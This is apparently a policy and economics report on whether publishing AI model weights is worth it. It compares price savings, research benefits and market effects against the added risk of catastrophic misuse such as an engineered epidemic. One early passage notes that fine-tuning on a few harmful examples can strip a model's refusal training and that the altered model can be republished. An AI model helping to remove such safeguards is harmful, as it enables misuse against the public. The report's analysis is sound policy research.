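# Estimating the benefits of open-weight AI models against the risk of catastrophic misuse

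## What is being weighed when model weights are published

An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, modify and run. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude 4, stays on servers that its developer controls, and outsiders use it through an app or through an API, which lets their own programs send it requests. The term "open source", which people often use for open-weight models, does not fit most of them because their developers withhold the training code and data.

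Publishing a model's weights brings modest benefits to many people, including lower prices, competition, easier research and outside scrutiny. The gravest harm that critics fear is a single rare event that could kill millions, such as an epidemic that someone engineers with a model's help. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls for cost-benefit analysis of such releases in place of a standing commitment to openness, and gives the example of a model with expert virology skills becoming available to people with none. Such an analysis requires numerical estimates of the benefits and the harm, and a clear idea of what would happen without the release.

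### The controls that publication removes

A company that hosts its own model can log requests, check who its customers are, cut off an account, filter inputs and outputs, and fix a fault for every user at once. Publishing the weights removes all of these controls. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) stress in the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* that publication cannot be reversed. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters many casual misusers, but copies already saved stay in circulation. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it.

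Training a model to refuse harmful requests is one safeguard that remains when its weights are published, but it is weak. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, report that further training (fine-tuning) on a small number of harmful examples can undo it, and that one skilled team can then republish the altered model for people who could not have altered it themselves. The admission is somewhat more credible because Z.AI, which wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, publishes open-weight models itself.

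In practice, open and closed models differ less than this suggests. According to Tse and colleagues, customers who are allowed to fine-tune a hosted closed model can override its safeguards. And someone who has a model's weights may still be unable to run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Beyond Release* that Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model needs at least eight specialised chips, even at reduced numerical precision, which cost about 200,000 dollars before the servers. Renting lowers the entry cost, and some small models run on a personal computer.

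Developers also have options between full publication and none. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model, then widened access and opened an API, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. The order matters because a developer that withholds weights can still release them later, but cannot undo their publication.

### Five properties and the idea of marginal risk

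*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that set open-weight models apart: broader access, greater customisability, the ability to run and adapt the model on one's own hardware, the developer's inability to withdraw the model after release, and the developer's inability to monitor or moderate its use.

Most of the properties that distinguish open-weight models bring both benefits and risks. The access that lets a developer adapt a model to a neglected language also lets someone else train away its refusals. Running a model locally keeps medical records inside the hospital, but it also prevents the model's developer from seeing misuse. Because published weights cannot be withdrawn, researchers can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same system, which is impossible with closed models that companies have retired.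 Kapoor and colleagues also note limits to the benefits. Without the training data, for instance, researchers cannot trace where a model's biases come from, and open models do little to reduce concentration among the makers of specialised chips.

For the harms, their central idea is marginal risk: the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools and models already make possible. A language model that gives accurate facts about a dangerous pathogen sounds alarming, but if a web search gives the same facts, the model has added little. Their framework for assessing any one kind of misuse has six steps:

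1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open-weight models.
3. Establish what defences already exist, whether technical or legal.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily society could build new defences, including with the help of the models themselves.
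6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Six of seven earlier misuse studies were incomplete when checked against these steps. None of the six alone shows that open-weight models raise the risk to society, though that does not make them wrong. The studies also covered different steps and made different assumptions, which helps explain why the debate had kept repeating itself.

Kapoor and colleagues then applied the framework to two cases. They found a considerable marginal risk from sexualised images of real people made without their consent, with documented victims and no good defence in sight. They judged the marginal risk from automated discovery of software flaws to be low. That second judgement, made in February 2024, depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and on the balance between attack and defence not shifting dramatically. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues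 reported more evidence of AI being used in real cyberattacks, so the risk would need to be reassessed.

### Putting both sides in one formula

The six steps do not settle whether to release anything. Kapoor and colleagues point out that their framework has no mechanism for trading the benefits of a release against its marginal risk, and that it leaves out the cost of withholding a model. The simplest mechanism of that kind turns both sides into money:

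net value per year = B − (Δp × D × v)

- B is the benefit, in dollars per year: what people gain from the release that they would otherwise have gone without.
- Δp is the added probability of catastrophe, meaning the yearly chance with the release minus the yearly chance without it. It can be negative, if the model helps defenders more than attackers.
- D is the number of deaths if the catastrophe happens.
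- v is the value of a statistical life, the sum that regulators use to convert a small reduction in deaths into money.

The value of a statistical life is based on what people would pay to slightly reduce their risk of death, not on the price of a particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay 50 dollars to cut their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay 5 million dollars, and on average one fewer of them would die. The value of a statistical life for that group is therefore 5 million dollars. The figure is lower in poor countries because people there have less to spend, and an epidemic would not stay in rich countries. This report therefore uses a range of 1 to 10 million dollars.

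In an invented example, a release brings users benefits worth 5 billion dollars a year but raises the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic by 1 in 10,000. If such an epidemic would kill 10 million people, the release causes 1,000 expected deaths a year. This figure is an average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, and in nearly every year the true number is zero. If each statistical life is valued at 1 million dollars, the expected harm is 1 billion dollars a year and the release has a net benefit of 4 billion. Raising that value to 10 million dollars increases the expected harm to 10 billion and produces a net loss of 5 billion, even though the model is the same.

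An epidemic has many possible death tolls, so a fuller version replaces Δp × D with a sum over them, each multiplied by its own added probability. The rarest and largest tolls may contribute most of the total.

The formula is crude in other ways. It omits injuries, economic damage and every misuse that kills nobody, including the sexualised images that Kapoor and colleagues found most clearly harmful. Some effects that belong in B have no price, and some could be either benefits or harms. For example, the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists whether open-weight releases increase or reduce market concentration as a gap in the evidence. Using v is also questionable, because it reflects what people pay to avoid small risks to themselves, which are very different from the loss of a tenth of humanity.

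*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) offers a more elaborate model of the same decision. It treats benefit and expected harm as flows over time, discounts later years, and adds a one-time penalty for open release because nobody can recall the copies. It also includes the time until a substitute for the withheld model becomes available. Like the simple formula, it takes the social value of a catastrophe, the hardest number to estimate, as an input. Its rankings of release policies therefore hold only for the value the user enters.

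### Compared with what?

Both B and Δp are differences between a world with the release and a world without it. The world without it is the counterfactual, and there are at least three candidates. The table applies each one to the invented case, assuming 10 million deaths per catastrophe and $10 million per statistical life throughout.

| If the weights were not published, there would be | Added benefit per year | Added yearly chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths per year | Net value per year |
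|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model, closed and well guarded | $5 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | −$5 billion |
| No such model at all | $40 billion | 1.2 in 10,000 | 1,200 | +$28 billion |
| The same model, closed, until another developer's equal open model appears three months later | $1.25 billion (first year only) | 0.25 in 10,000 (first year only) | 250 | −$1.25 billion |

When an open release is compared with a closed release of the same model, the only benefits to count are the lower price, customisation, privacy and research on the weights that openness adds, because most users would have had a capable model anyway. But nearly all of the added risk from missing safeguards counts against the open release. The size of that risk depends on how well the closed version's safeguards work, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is inherently safe.

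If the alternative to publishing the weights is that no such model exists, all the value people get from using the model counts as a benefit. That total is far larger than the benefit measured against a closed model. The added risk grows much less in this example, because a well-guarded closed model would have added little risk itself. The result therefore changes from a net loss to a large net gain. But this comparison suits a decision about whether to build the model, which a developer with a finished model has already made. Advocates of openness who cite the total value of a model's use are making this comparison without saying so.

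Developers who say that withholding a model would achieve nothing tend to assume that a rival will release an equal one. The argument has some force. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) estimates that open-weight models catch up with closed ones in only a few months, and Bengio and colleagues put the lead of closed models at less than a year. If an equal open model is about to appear anyway, releasing this one only brings the benefits and the danger forward by the length of the gap. That shrinks both by the same factor, so the decision matters less, but it does not change whether the release does more harm than good.

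Delay rarely affects benefits and risks equally, since defenders may use the extra months to patch systems or prepare. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) sets out conditions that must hold for an equally capable model from another developer to cancel the added risk. The paper is about companies that loosen their safeguards because a competitor has weaker ones, but the reasoning also applies to publishing weights. Malicious users must know that the other model exists and can help them, and they must be able to switch to it easily. The two models together must also give them no more than either one alone, which Williams and colleagues consider unlikely because models differ in their strengths. A famous developer's release could therefore add risk even when an equally capable but obscure model is already available. The same obstacles can limit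 the obscure model's benefits, since a small firm may never hear of it either.

A rival's decision to publish may also depend on whether this developer publishes. If other developers publish partly because their competitors do, or build directly on weights their competitors have published, then holding back would delay them too, and the argument that "it would have happened anyway" is weaker than it looks.

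### One release or all of them

The estimated effect of one release can differ greatly from that of all open-weight models together, as OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 shows. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that the model scored just 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of the tacit knowledge and troubleshooting needed for biological work. Other open-weight models of the time, from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, did about as well, so the release added little by comparison. But the best models on the test, including open ones, scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so the change could be large compared with a world that had no open-weight models.

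Small increases in risk also add up. Ten successive releases that each raise the yearly chance of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000 together raise it by 1 in 10,000, the figure in the invented case, though none of the ten looks serious when its developer compares it with the one before. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces the problem to whether developers measure added risk against the world before modern AI systems or against the world with the most dangerous models already in it. Developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. Williams and colleagues looked at thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks and counted at least six companies whose documents refer to risk relative to competitors' models. The remedy in the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* is to set a tolerable level of total risk first and then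 judge each addition against that level.

The same is true of benefits, though writers on the subject notice this less often. If ten interchangeable open models exist, users lose almost nothing when one is removed, but they lose everything that open models provide if all ten are.

Some published figures cover the whole supply of open models, such as estimates of what all their users save in a year, while others cover a single release, such as tests that compare a new model with its predecessors. Subtracting the harm of one release from the benefit of the whole supply will nearly always favour openness, and subtracting the harm of the whole supply from the benefit of one release will nearly always favour closure. The right level depends on who is deciding. A developer controls one release, but a government that considers banning open weights above some level of capability, or paying for their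 development, is acting on the whole supply and needs the larger figure for both benefit and harm.

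## Price and usage data: what users save with open models

Lower prices are the easiest benefit of open models to measure. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) estimated that buyers could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching from closed models to open ones that were cheaper and scored better on standard tests. Most buyers did not switch, so this figure represents potential savings. Nagle and Yue estimated that open models already save their users far less, between $0.35 billion and $1.23 billion a year. Both estimates are based on records from one small marketplace.

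### Prices and market shares on OpenRouter

OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers buy access to AI models. With one account, a developer can send requests to hundreds of open and closed models. OpenRouter passes each request to a host, a company that runs the model on its servers. Hosts charge by the token, a fragment of text usually a little shorter than a word. OpenRouter handles between 0.3 and 1.06 percent of the business of running language models for paying developers, according to three different estimates.

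Nagle and Yue collected daily token counts and prices for the models on the platform from May to September 2025. Closed models accounted for about 80 percent of the tokens and over 95 percent of the revenue. In one week of September, Anthropic's models brought in $2.7 million, while the open models from the ten leading developers brought in $142,000 combined.

The revenue gap is much wider than the usage gap because open models are cheaper. In summer 2025, the usage-weighted average price of a million tokens was $1.86 for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. Nagle and Yue attribute the difference mainly to competition between hosts. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3, an open model, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had five listings, all at the same price, presumably because Anthropic sets it.

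Lower quality explains only part of the gap. Open models scored about 90 percent as high as closed ones on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. The average time an open model needed to match the best closed score on that test fell from 27 weeks in early 2024 to 13 weeks in early 2025.

A second group of economists found a similar price gap by another method. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) compared the prices of 152 models on OpenRouter with their scores on an index of eight benchmarks. Open models cost about 87 percent less than closed ones with the same score, after adjusting for differences such as how much text a model can take in at once. Other versions of the calculation give between 85 and 91 percent. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis kept the round figure of 90 percent in the 2026 version of the paper, published in the *Journal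 of Economic Perspectives*.

### From a cheaper model to 24.8 billion dollars

To turn the price gap into a sum of money, Nagle and Yue first looked at the closed models in use each week from June to August 2025 and identified those that scored lower on a benchmark and cost more than some open model. They call these closed models "dominated". OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for example, scored 0.67 on GPQA and cost 2 dollars per million tokens. Qwen 235B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 0.75 and cost 18 cents, yet customers used GPT-4.1 far more.

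They then reassigned all of each dominated model's tokens to an open rival and added up the price differences. Where several rivals qualified, they tried choosing the best performer, the cheapest, and the best value for money in turn. They repeated this for each of four benchmarks. The savings ranged from 57.4 to 80.0 percent of everything customers spent on OpenRouter, with a median of 70.6 percent. Over a year, the savings would come to between 104 and 146 million dollars, on a platform with yearly revenue of about 182 million.

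Turning millions into billions requires the size of the whole market, and here the numbers get shakier. Nagle and Yue prefer an estimate based on a survey of technical leaders at 150 companies by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm. They read the survey as showing spending of 3.5 billion dollars in 2024 and 8.4 billion in the first half of 2025, and they fitted an exponential curve through the two totals:

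spending rate = 0.896 × e^(2.304t)

The rate is in billions of dollars a year, and t is the number of years since the start of 2024. The curve gives $26.7 billion for the second half of 2025 and therefore $35.1 billion for the year. The $24.8 billion is 70.6 percent of that. The full range, $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion, comes from using the lowest and highest savings rates and two other market sizes, one based on Google's published token counts and the other on estimates of OpenAI's revenue.

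Three quarters of the preferred market-size estimate is a projection for six months that the survey did not cover. An appendix to the paper fits two gentler curves to the same two totals, which put the market at $21.2 billion and $24.9 billion. The headline range excludes both estimates, which would lower the median savings to about $15 billion and $17.6 billion.

The survey figures may also be yearly rates measured at two moments, rather than totals for a year and a half-year. Demirer and colleagues cite the same figures, but describe them as spending that rose from 3.5 billion dollars at the start of 2025 to 8.4 billion by the middle of the year. If that description is right, exponential growth at the pace between those two points implies a 2025 market of only about 9.5 billion dollars and savings of about 6.7 billion.

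### Are the savings real?

Averaged over the four benchmarks, 79 percent of the tokens that customers sent to closed models went to dominated ones. This makes most of that usage look like a mistake, which is some reason to doubt that the benchmarks measure quality well.

The comparison used one benchmark at a time, so an open model could count as superior to its closed rival for its science scores even if it wrote worse code. The share of dominated tokens was highest, at 87 percent, on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming competition puzzles. Demirer and colleagues report that programming accounts for nearly half of recent use on OpenRouter. Much of that is probably work on large existing programs, and short puzzles are a poor test of that work.

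Nagle and Yue acknowledge that price and test scores cannot fully explain what people buy. Even after adjusting for both, they found that open models received 63 to 88 percent fewer tokens than closed ones, although the result loses statistical significance in versions of the analysis that let the effect of test scores differ between open and closed models. Some of the possible reasons they list are things a buyer may sensibly pay for, such as reliability, a supplier that accepts legal responsibility, or not having to rewrite prompts tuned to one model. Others are errors. For example, some companies told them they feared that queries to a Chinese model would reach China even if they ran it on their own machines.

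How much of the 24.8 billion dollars is a real loss depends on why buyers stay with closed models. Those who stay out of ignorance are losing money, and better information could recover it. Those who stay because the closed model works better for them would lose something by switching, and the price difference is roughly what they pay to avoid that loss. The paper cannot measure how much of the total falls into each group.

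Nagle and Yue note that customers could get some of the savings without open models, by switching from older closed models to newer, cheaper closed ones.

### What present users would lose

The paper's reverse test is more useful for a government considering a ban on open models. Nagle and Yue asked what current users of open models would pay if those models did not exist. They reassigned each open model's tokens to the cheapest closed model that scored at least as well. Total spending on OpenRouter would have risen by only 1.0 to 3.5 percent, depending on the benchmark and the matching rule.

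On OpenRouter, that is about 2 to 6 million dollars a year. Nagle and Yue scaled this up to the same 35.1 billion dollar market and got 0.35 to 1.23 billion dollars, so this smaller estimate depends on the same guess about market size as the larger one. The table applies their percentages to each candidate market size. They published the savings in the first three rows and the extra cost in the first row; the other figures are calculated from their percentages.

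| Basis for the size of the 2025 market | Market size | Savings if buyers left dominated closed models (low / median / high) | Extra cost if open models disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo survey, exponential curve | $35.1 billion | $20.1 / 24.8 / 28.1 billion | $0.35–1.23 billion |
| Google's token counts | $42.7 billion | $24.5 / 30.2 / 34.2 billion | $0.43–1.49 billion |
| OpenAI's revenue from developers | $60.4 billion | $34.7 / 42.6 / 48.3 billion | $0.60–2.11 billion |
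| Menlo survey, power curve | $24.9 billion | $14.3 / 17.6 / 19.9 billion | $0.25–0.87 billion |
| Menlo survey, straight line | $21.2 billion | $12.2 / 15.0 / 17.0 billion | $0.21–0.74 billion |
| Menlo survey, read as yearly rates | $9.5 billion | $5.5 / 6.7 / 7.6 billion | $0.10–0.33 billion |

Whatever the market size, the median potential savings are 20 to 70 times as large as the savings open models already bring.

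Losing open models would add little to total spending, even though they sell for an eighth of the usual price. One reason is that they take only about 4 percent of the revenue, so even a large increase in their users' bills is small next to the total. The other is that those users could switch to inexpensive closed models, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite. Dividing the extra cost by the 4 percent that users of open models now spend suggests that their bills would rise by roughly 25 to 85 percent, far less than eightfold.

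The loss would be smaller still if the developers of today's open models kept offering them as closed services. The reverse test removes the models, while a rule against publishing weights would only stop other companies from hosting them. DeepSeek could keep selling access to its own models, though without fifteen competitors to keep its price down.

A ban would also end the chance of larger savings later, which is the only reason the 24.8 billion dollars matters to the decision. If buyers eventually saved a tenth of that, they would save about 2.5 billion dollars a year, twice the top of the reverse-test range. Nagle and Yue expect something like this because businesses were also slow to trust open-source software. But their forecast is much weaker evidence than data on what buyers already do.

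### The effect on closed models' prices

The reverse test assumes that closed models would cost the same without open ones, which may leave out the largest part of the benefit. Closed models account for about 33.6 billion dollars of the 35.1 billion market, so if their developers raised prices by 3.7 percent, buyers would pay an extra 1.23 billion for the same use. A 10 percent rise would cost them about 3.4 billion.

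Neither group of economists measured how much open models hold down the prices of closed ones, though Nagle and Yue think cheap open alternatives probably do restrain them. In *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, the newsletter writer asator quotes passages from the 2026 journal article that attribute falling prices to more efficient models, better hardware and competition, including from open models. Together these cut the lowest price for GPT-4-level performance about a thousandfold in two years, but the passages don't include an estimate of how much each contributed.

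The price records in the 2025 paper give some reason to expect a modest effect. Most closed models kept their launch price while they were on sale. Weighted by use, closed prices changed in 0.9 percent of weekly observations and open prices in 10.5 percent. New versions of closed models often launched at the previous version's price, as Claude 4 Sonnet did after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Customers also seem reluctant to switch models. In Microsoft's records for its Azure cloud service, more than half of firms used a single model in any month, and most of the others relied on one model for over 90 percent of their use.

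Open models may still put strong pressure on closed developers. A closed developer can respond by offering a better model at the same price, or by launching a budget model beside its expensive one, and price lists would show no cut in either case. Competition may also have kept some prices flat that would otherwise have risen.

Some of what buyers save through lower prices may be a loss to developers rather than a gain to society. In the simulation by Nagle and Yue, switching lowers the average price from 1.72 dollars to 50 cents per million tokens. The buyer saves 1.22 dollars, but the developer of the closed model loses the sale. If the two models cost about the same to run, nearly all of that saving is a transfer from the developer to the buyer. Nagle and Yue attribute most of the price gap to competition rather than cheaper technology, so by their explanation much of the 24.8 billion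 dollars would be such a transfer. Using the whole sum as B in the formula for net value leaves out the developers' losses. A government might have reasons to leave them out deliberately, for instance if the developers are foreign or have too much market power.

### Would lower prices lead to more use?

Adding up the savings on existing tokens leaves out the gains to people who could previously afford little or no use of a model. The size of those gains depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 percent.

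Demirer and colleagues estimated how buyers respond to price by studying open models that several hosts sell at different prices. Every host runs the same weights, so the quality of the answers should be about equal, which isolates the effect of price. Their regression compares each host's daily tokens with its price, controlling for speed, delay, lasting differences between hosts, and each model's popularity on each day. A host whose price was 1 percent lower served about 1.1 percent more tokens.

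That estimate is too high for the market as a whole. A cheaper host takes customers from other hosts of the same model, which adds nothing to total use. OpenRouter's software also favors cheap hosts by default when it selects a host for the customer, so some of the measured response comes from automatic routing. Demirer and colleagues conclude that total use responds less than one for one to price changes in the short run, but they don't rule out a larger response over several years as firms find new uses for cheaper models.

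Both estimates by Nagle and Yue treat the amount of use as fixed. If the elasticity for the whole market were exactly one, a 70.6 percent price cut would be worth 35.1 billion × ln(1 ÷ 0.294), or about 43 billion dollars, because users would gain from new uses as well as save on existing ones. The reverse test overstates the loss, because people who face higher prices cut back and so lose somewhat less than the increase in the bill for unchanged use.

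### Benefits that OpenRouter's records miss

The data exclude anyone who downloads an open model and runs it on their own computers. They also exclude customers of versions adapted by further training, which Nagle and Yue left out because those versions do not trade in a standard market. The method therefore gives privacy and customisation a value of zero. Chatbot subscriptions and models that make images or video are also excluded.

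What developers learn from each other's published models may be a larger omission. Nagle and Yue say this learning, together with further training, could be worth more than everything they measured.

Switching costs affect both estimates. A company that moves to another model has to rewrite its prompts and test the results, which makes the $24.8 billion in savings harder to achieve. Users forced off open models would face similar costs, but the reverse test leaves them out.

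OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. Many are young firms that build apps, and they have chosen a service designed for trying out different models. Nagle and Yue argue that such customers are more open to open models than most, so buyers elsewhere probably miss out on even more savings. If so, present savings across the hosted market are lower than 0.35 to 1.23 billion dollars. But private use of downloaded models would add to the savings, so it is hard to say whether the true total is higher or lower.

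### Shifts in usage since 2025

Estimates of open models' share vary even within OpenRouter. Nagle and Yue found 15 to 30 percent of tokens between May and September 2025. Demirer and colleagues write in their introduction that the share stayed below 30 percent, but later report that it rose from about 25 percent in January to 45 percent in August and fell back to 25 percent by December. Tunguz (2025), an investor who summarised OpenRouter's own study, gives 22 to 25 percent for most of the year, with a brief peak of 35 percent. Some of the variation may come from how each study treats models that hosts offer for free.

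Open models appear to have overtaken proprietary models in share of use on OpenRouter in 2026, according to *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share*, which uses the platform's daily token counts by developer. Those counts need careful reading because several developers, including OpenAI and Google, have both open and closed models. Free offers can also skew the totals, so the analysis leaves out two weeks of use of a Xiaomi model in March and April, when Xiaomi was giving it away.

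At the average prices of summer 2025, open models would earn only about 11 percent of the revenue even if they processed half of all tokens. Their users' savings would grow more noticeably. If open models processed half of all tokens instead of a fifth, and the price gap to the cheapest closed substitutes stayed the same, the savings estimated by the reverse test would be roughly 0.85 to 3 billion dollars a year in a market of 35.1 billion.

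## Event studies and publication records: effects on research and markets

Price records don't capture most of what researchers do with published weights. Several studies have looked for the benefits of this work in the code researchers upload, the models they name in their papers, and the interest rates on government bonds, which may shift when a release changes investors' expectations for the economy. Scientists clearly use open models a lot, and one major release probably led to more research. Nobody seems to have put a value on that research, and the bond-market results fit both a hopeful and a disastrous view of open releases.

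### Research activity after LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA, a large language model, on 24 February 2023 and offered its weights to researchers who applied for them. In *Open Sourcing GPTs*, Habibi (2025) measured whether people who study language models did more work afterwards, using their activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. GitHub logs each user's contributions, which are mostly saved changes to code but also include reviews and problem reports.

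Habibi compared about 6,400 people who had contributed code to papers on language models, the group LLaMA should have affected, with about 4,800 contributors to 20 popular projects not directly related to AI, leaving out Meta's staff. The study measured each person's weekly contributions against that person's average before LLaMA's release, so a move from two a week to three was a 50 percent rise. The estimated effect is the change among language-model researchers minus the change in the comparison group.

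The researchers' activity fell in the first week, perhaps because they were trying out the new model, then rose for five or six weeks and levelled off. The main estimate is a 120 percent rise relative to the comparison group, with rises of 135 percent for academics and 89 percent for people in industry. Other methods and time windows give estimates between 40 and 140 percent.

These percentages make the extra work look larger than it was, because the average gives each person's percentage rise equal weight. Someone who goes from one contribution in ten weeks to one a week shows a 900 percent rise, while someone who goes from ten a week to eleven shows 10 percent. In raw counts, the increase was 0.78 contributions per researcher per week. A second calculation on raw counts gives 1.133, which Habibi does not explain. If it is the ratio of activity with the release to activity without it, as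 its small margin of error suggests, total activity rose by only about 13 percent. In public code, the increase was statistically significant for academics but not for people in industry.

It is also hard to show that LLaMA caused the rise. ChatGPT had come out less than three months earlier, and OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. Programmers outside AI had less reason to respond to either, so the estimated effect of LLaMA includes the effect of anything else that excited language-model researchers that spring. Habibi has no data on who used LLaMA. The start date is also unclear, since Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, notes that someone leaked the weights to the public on 3 March, only eleven days before GPT-4 appeared.

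Language-model researchers were already becoming more active than the comparison group before the release, but Habibi's estimate stayed about the same after allowing for a steady trend. The increase was smaller but still significant when the data ended the day before GPT-4's release, and daily counts show no jump afterward. These checks do not rule out the possibility that interest started by ChatGPT was still accelerating. Habibi accepts that the data cannot support strong causal claims and aims only to show that an open release can stimulate research, for which the evidence is fairly good.

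Evidence from LLaMA's release is less informative about a release today, because LLaMA gave researchers something they had lacked, while a new open model in 2026 joins dozens of others. The gain from a release presumably depends on how much the model improves on existing open models, and developers are least willing to publish when that gap is large. Across 86 models, Habibi found that for each 10 points by which a model led the best open model on MMLU, a 100-point test of knowledge across many subjects, the developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to publish the weights.

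### Which models scientists use

In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) covered far more of science than Habibi did. They collected 522,248 papers that cite at least one of 1,629 foundation models, which are large pretrained models adaptable to many tasks. They used language models to sort the citations by whether the scientists had only mentioned the model, used it unchanged, or customised it through further training. Counting every citation as use would have overstated adoption over the previous five years by 160 percent.

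Since 2019, 78 percent of the models that scientists adopted have been open. Scientists customised the model in 40 percent of open adoptions and 18 percent of closed ones. This suggests that they find access to the weights useful, though two features of the data weaken the evidence.

Some of the gap in customisation probably comes from the type of model and the task, not from openness. Image-recognition models account for 62 percent of all use and language models for only 25 percent. Scientists routinely retrain image models to recognise, say, a particular kind of cell, whereas they can often just tell a large language model what to do. Open models' 78 percent share of adoptions also does not show that scientists preferred them, because open models made up about 85 percent of those known to be available. Of all the models in the database, 48 percent were open, 8.6 percent were available with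 restrictions, and the rest were unreleased or had no clear status.

Most of this use would also continue under a ban aimed at dangerous models. Nearly three quarters of the models scientists adopted in 2024 had fewer than a billion parameters, and a small image classifier raises no concern about helping to start an epidemic. From 2020 through 2023, use of closed models grew 423 percent a year, compared with 24 percent for open ones, though closed models started from a much lower base. Much of the growth in closed models came from language models with at least 100 billion parameters. By 2024, scientists had adopted models of that size fewer than 10,000 times.

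Being able to keep using a model after its developer retires it may matter more to scientists than these shares suggest. In every field, scientists tend to use models at least three years old, and in physics the average age is six years.

More recent data show open language models making up a growing share of research use. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched the full text of 21 million papers and found 157,446 published since January 2023 that used a language model as a tool or object of research. The count excludes papers that only disclosed using one for tasks such as editing. Because many papers compare several models, Dunivin separately analyzed those that used a single model family, where the choice better reflects the researchers' preferences. In the first half of 2026, 44.0 percent of these papers used an open family. The share using OpenAI's GPT models fell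 from 80.9 percent in 2023 to 44.2 percent.

This is consistent with the rapid growth of closed models that Trišović and colleagues found, because they measured growth rates only up to 2023, when GPT had few strong open rivals.

Chinese models account for most of the recent rise. In 2026, Alibaba's Qwen made up half of the open choices in single-family papers, and Chinese models together made up 60.5 percent. Meta's Llama fell from 12.0 percent of single-family papers in 2025 to 8.6 percent in 2026. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimates that authors at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of choosing an open model. They were much more likely than authors with no apparent link to China to choose a Chinese open model (37.1 percent versus 9.2 percent), but slightly less likely to choose an open model from elsewhere (15.0 percent versus 18.5 percent).

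Dunivin concludes that scientists are choosing particular products and that openness itself plays little part. The figures fit that conclusion, but the analysis by country is incomplete because Dunivin could find the authors' country for only 39.5 percent of the 2026 papers that used Qwen. The study also cannot separate price, performance, language and access as reasons for choosing a model. If researchers use Qwen mainly because it is cheap and works well in Chinese, Alibaba could preserve much of the benefit by offering the same model as an equally cheap closed service. A rule that stopped only American and European companies from publishing weights would leave researchers with the models that most of them now choose when they use an open one.

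### From research activity to money or lives

Including research among the benefits in the formula requires estimating how many projects happened only because the weights were open, what their results were worth, and how much later others would have reached the same results otherwise.

The present evidence is far from settling how much open weights benefit research. Trišović and colleagues estimate that 20,700 papers customised a foundation model in 2023. Their adoption shares imply that nearly 90 percent of customisations involve open models, which would be about 18,000 papers. If a tenth of those papers would not exist without open weights, the benefit is 180 million dollars a year at an average value to society of 100,000 dollars per paper, or 18 billion at 10 million per paper. Both the tenth and the values per paper are invented, and none of the studies helps to narrow either one. The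 average value is especially hard to estimate because a few discoveries probably account for most of the total, so a sample of ordinary papers would be little help.

The number of lives a model saves through research depends on how much sooner it leads to a discovery. If an adapted model helps scientists find a treatment that saves 1,000 lives a year, and others would have found it two years later, the model saves 2,000 lives in total. At 1 to 10 million dollars per statistical life, that is a one-time benefit of 2 to 20 billion dollars. Counting 1,000 lives every year from then on would overstate the benefit many times over.

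More research is not always a benefit. Part of the work after LLaMA went into making open models more capable, which can increase both their usefulness and the danger of misuse. Some researchers may also have dropped other valuable work to join in. Habibi's measure covers all of a person's contributions on GitHub, so moving between GitHub projects would not register as an increase, but the measure misses any work they gave up outside GitHub.

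No published study appears to complete the calculation. Habibi covers only contributions to code, and Dunivin only the choice of model. Trišović and colleagues go further, finding that use of a model with ten times as many parameters was associated with 1.2 times as many citations and publication in a somewhat more prestigious journal. But this may be because well-funded groups both use larger models and write more influential papers. The result also concerns model size, not openness, and many of the largest models are closed.

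### Bond yields around open and closed releases

Financial markets seem to offer a way around these steps, since investors have money at stake in guessing the total effect. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bond yields around major AI releases. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it today and holds it until it pays out, so it falls when investors bid up the price. A company's share price may rise only because that company expects higher profits, but government bonds have no direct link to AI, so a change in their yields is more likely to reflect expectations about the whole economy.

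The July 2026 version of the paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. All the models were closed. Andrews and Farboodi estimated the average change in yields for each trading day before and after a release, allowing for days that fall close to several releases, and added up the daily changes. They started counting before the release because outsiders often have early access. To check whether chance could explain the result, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates, keeping the same number of dates in each year.

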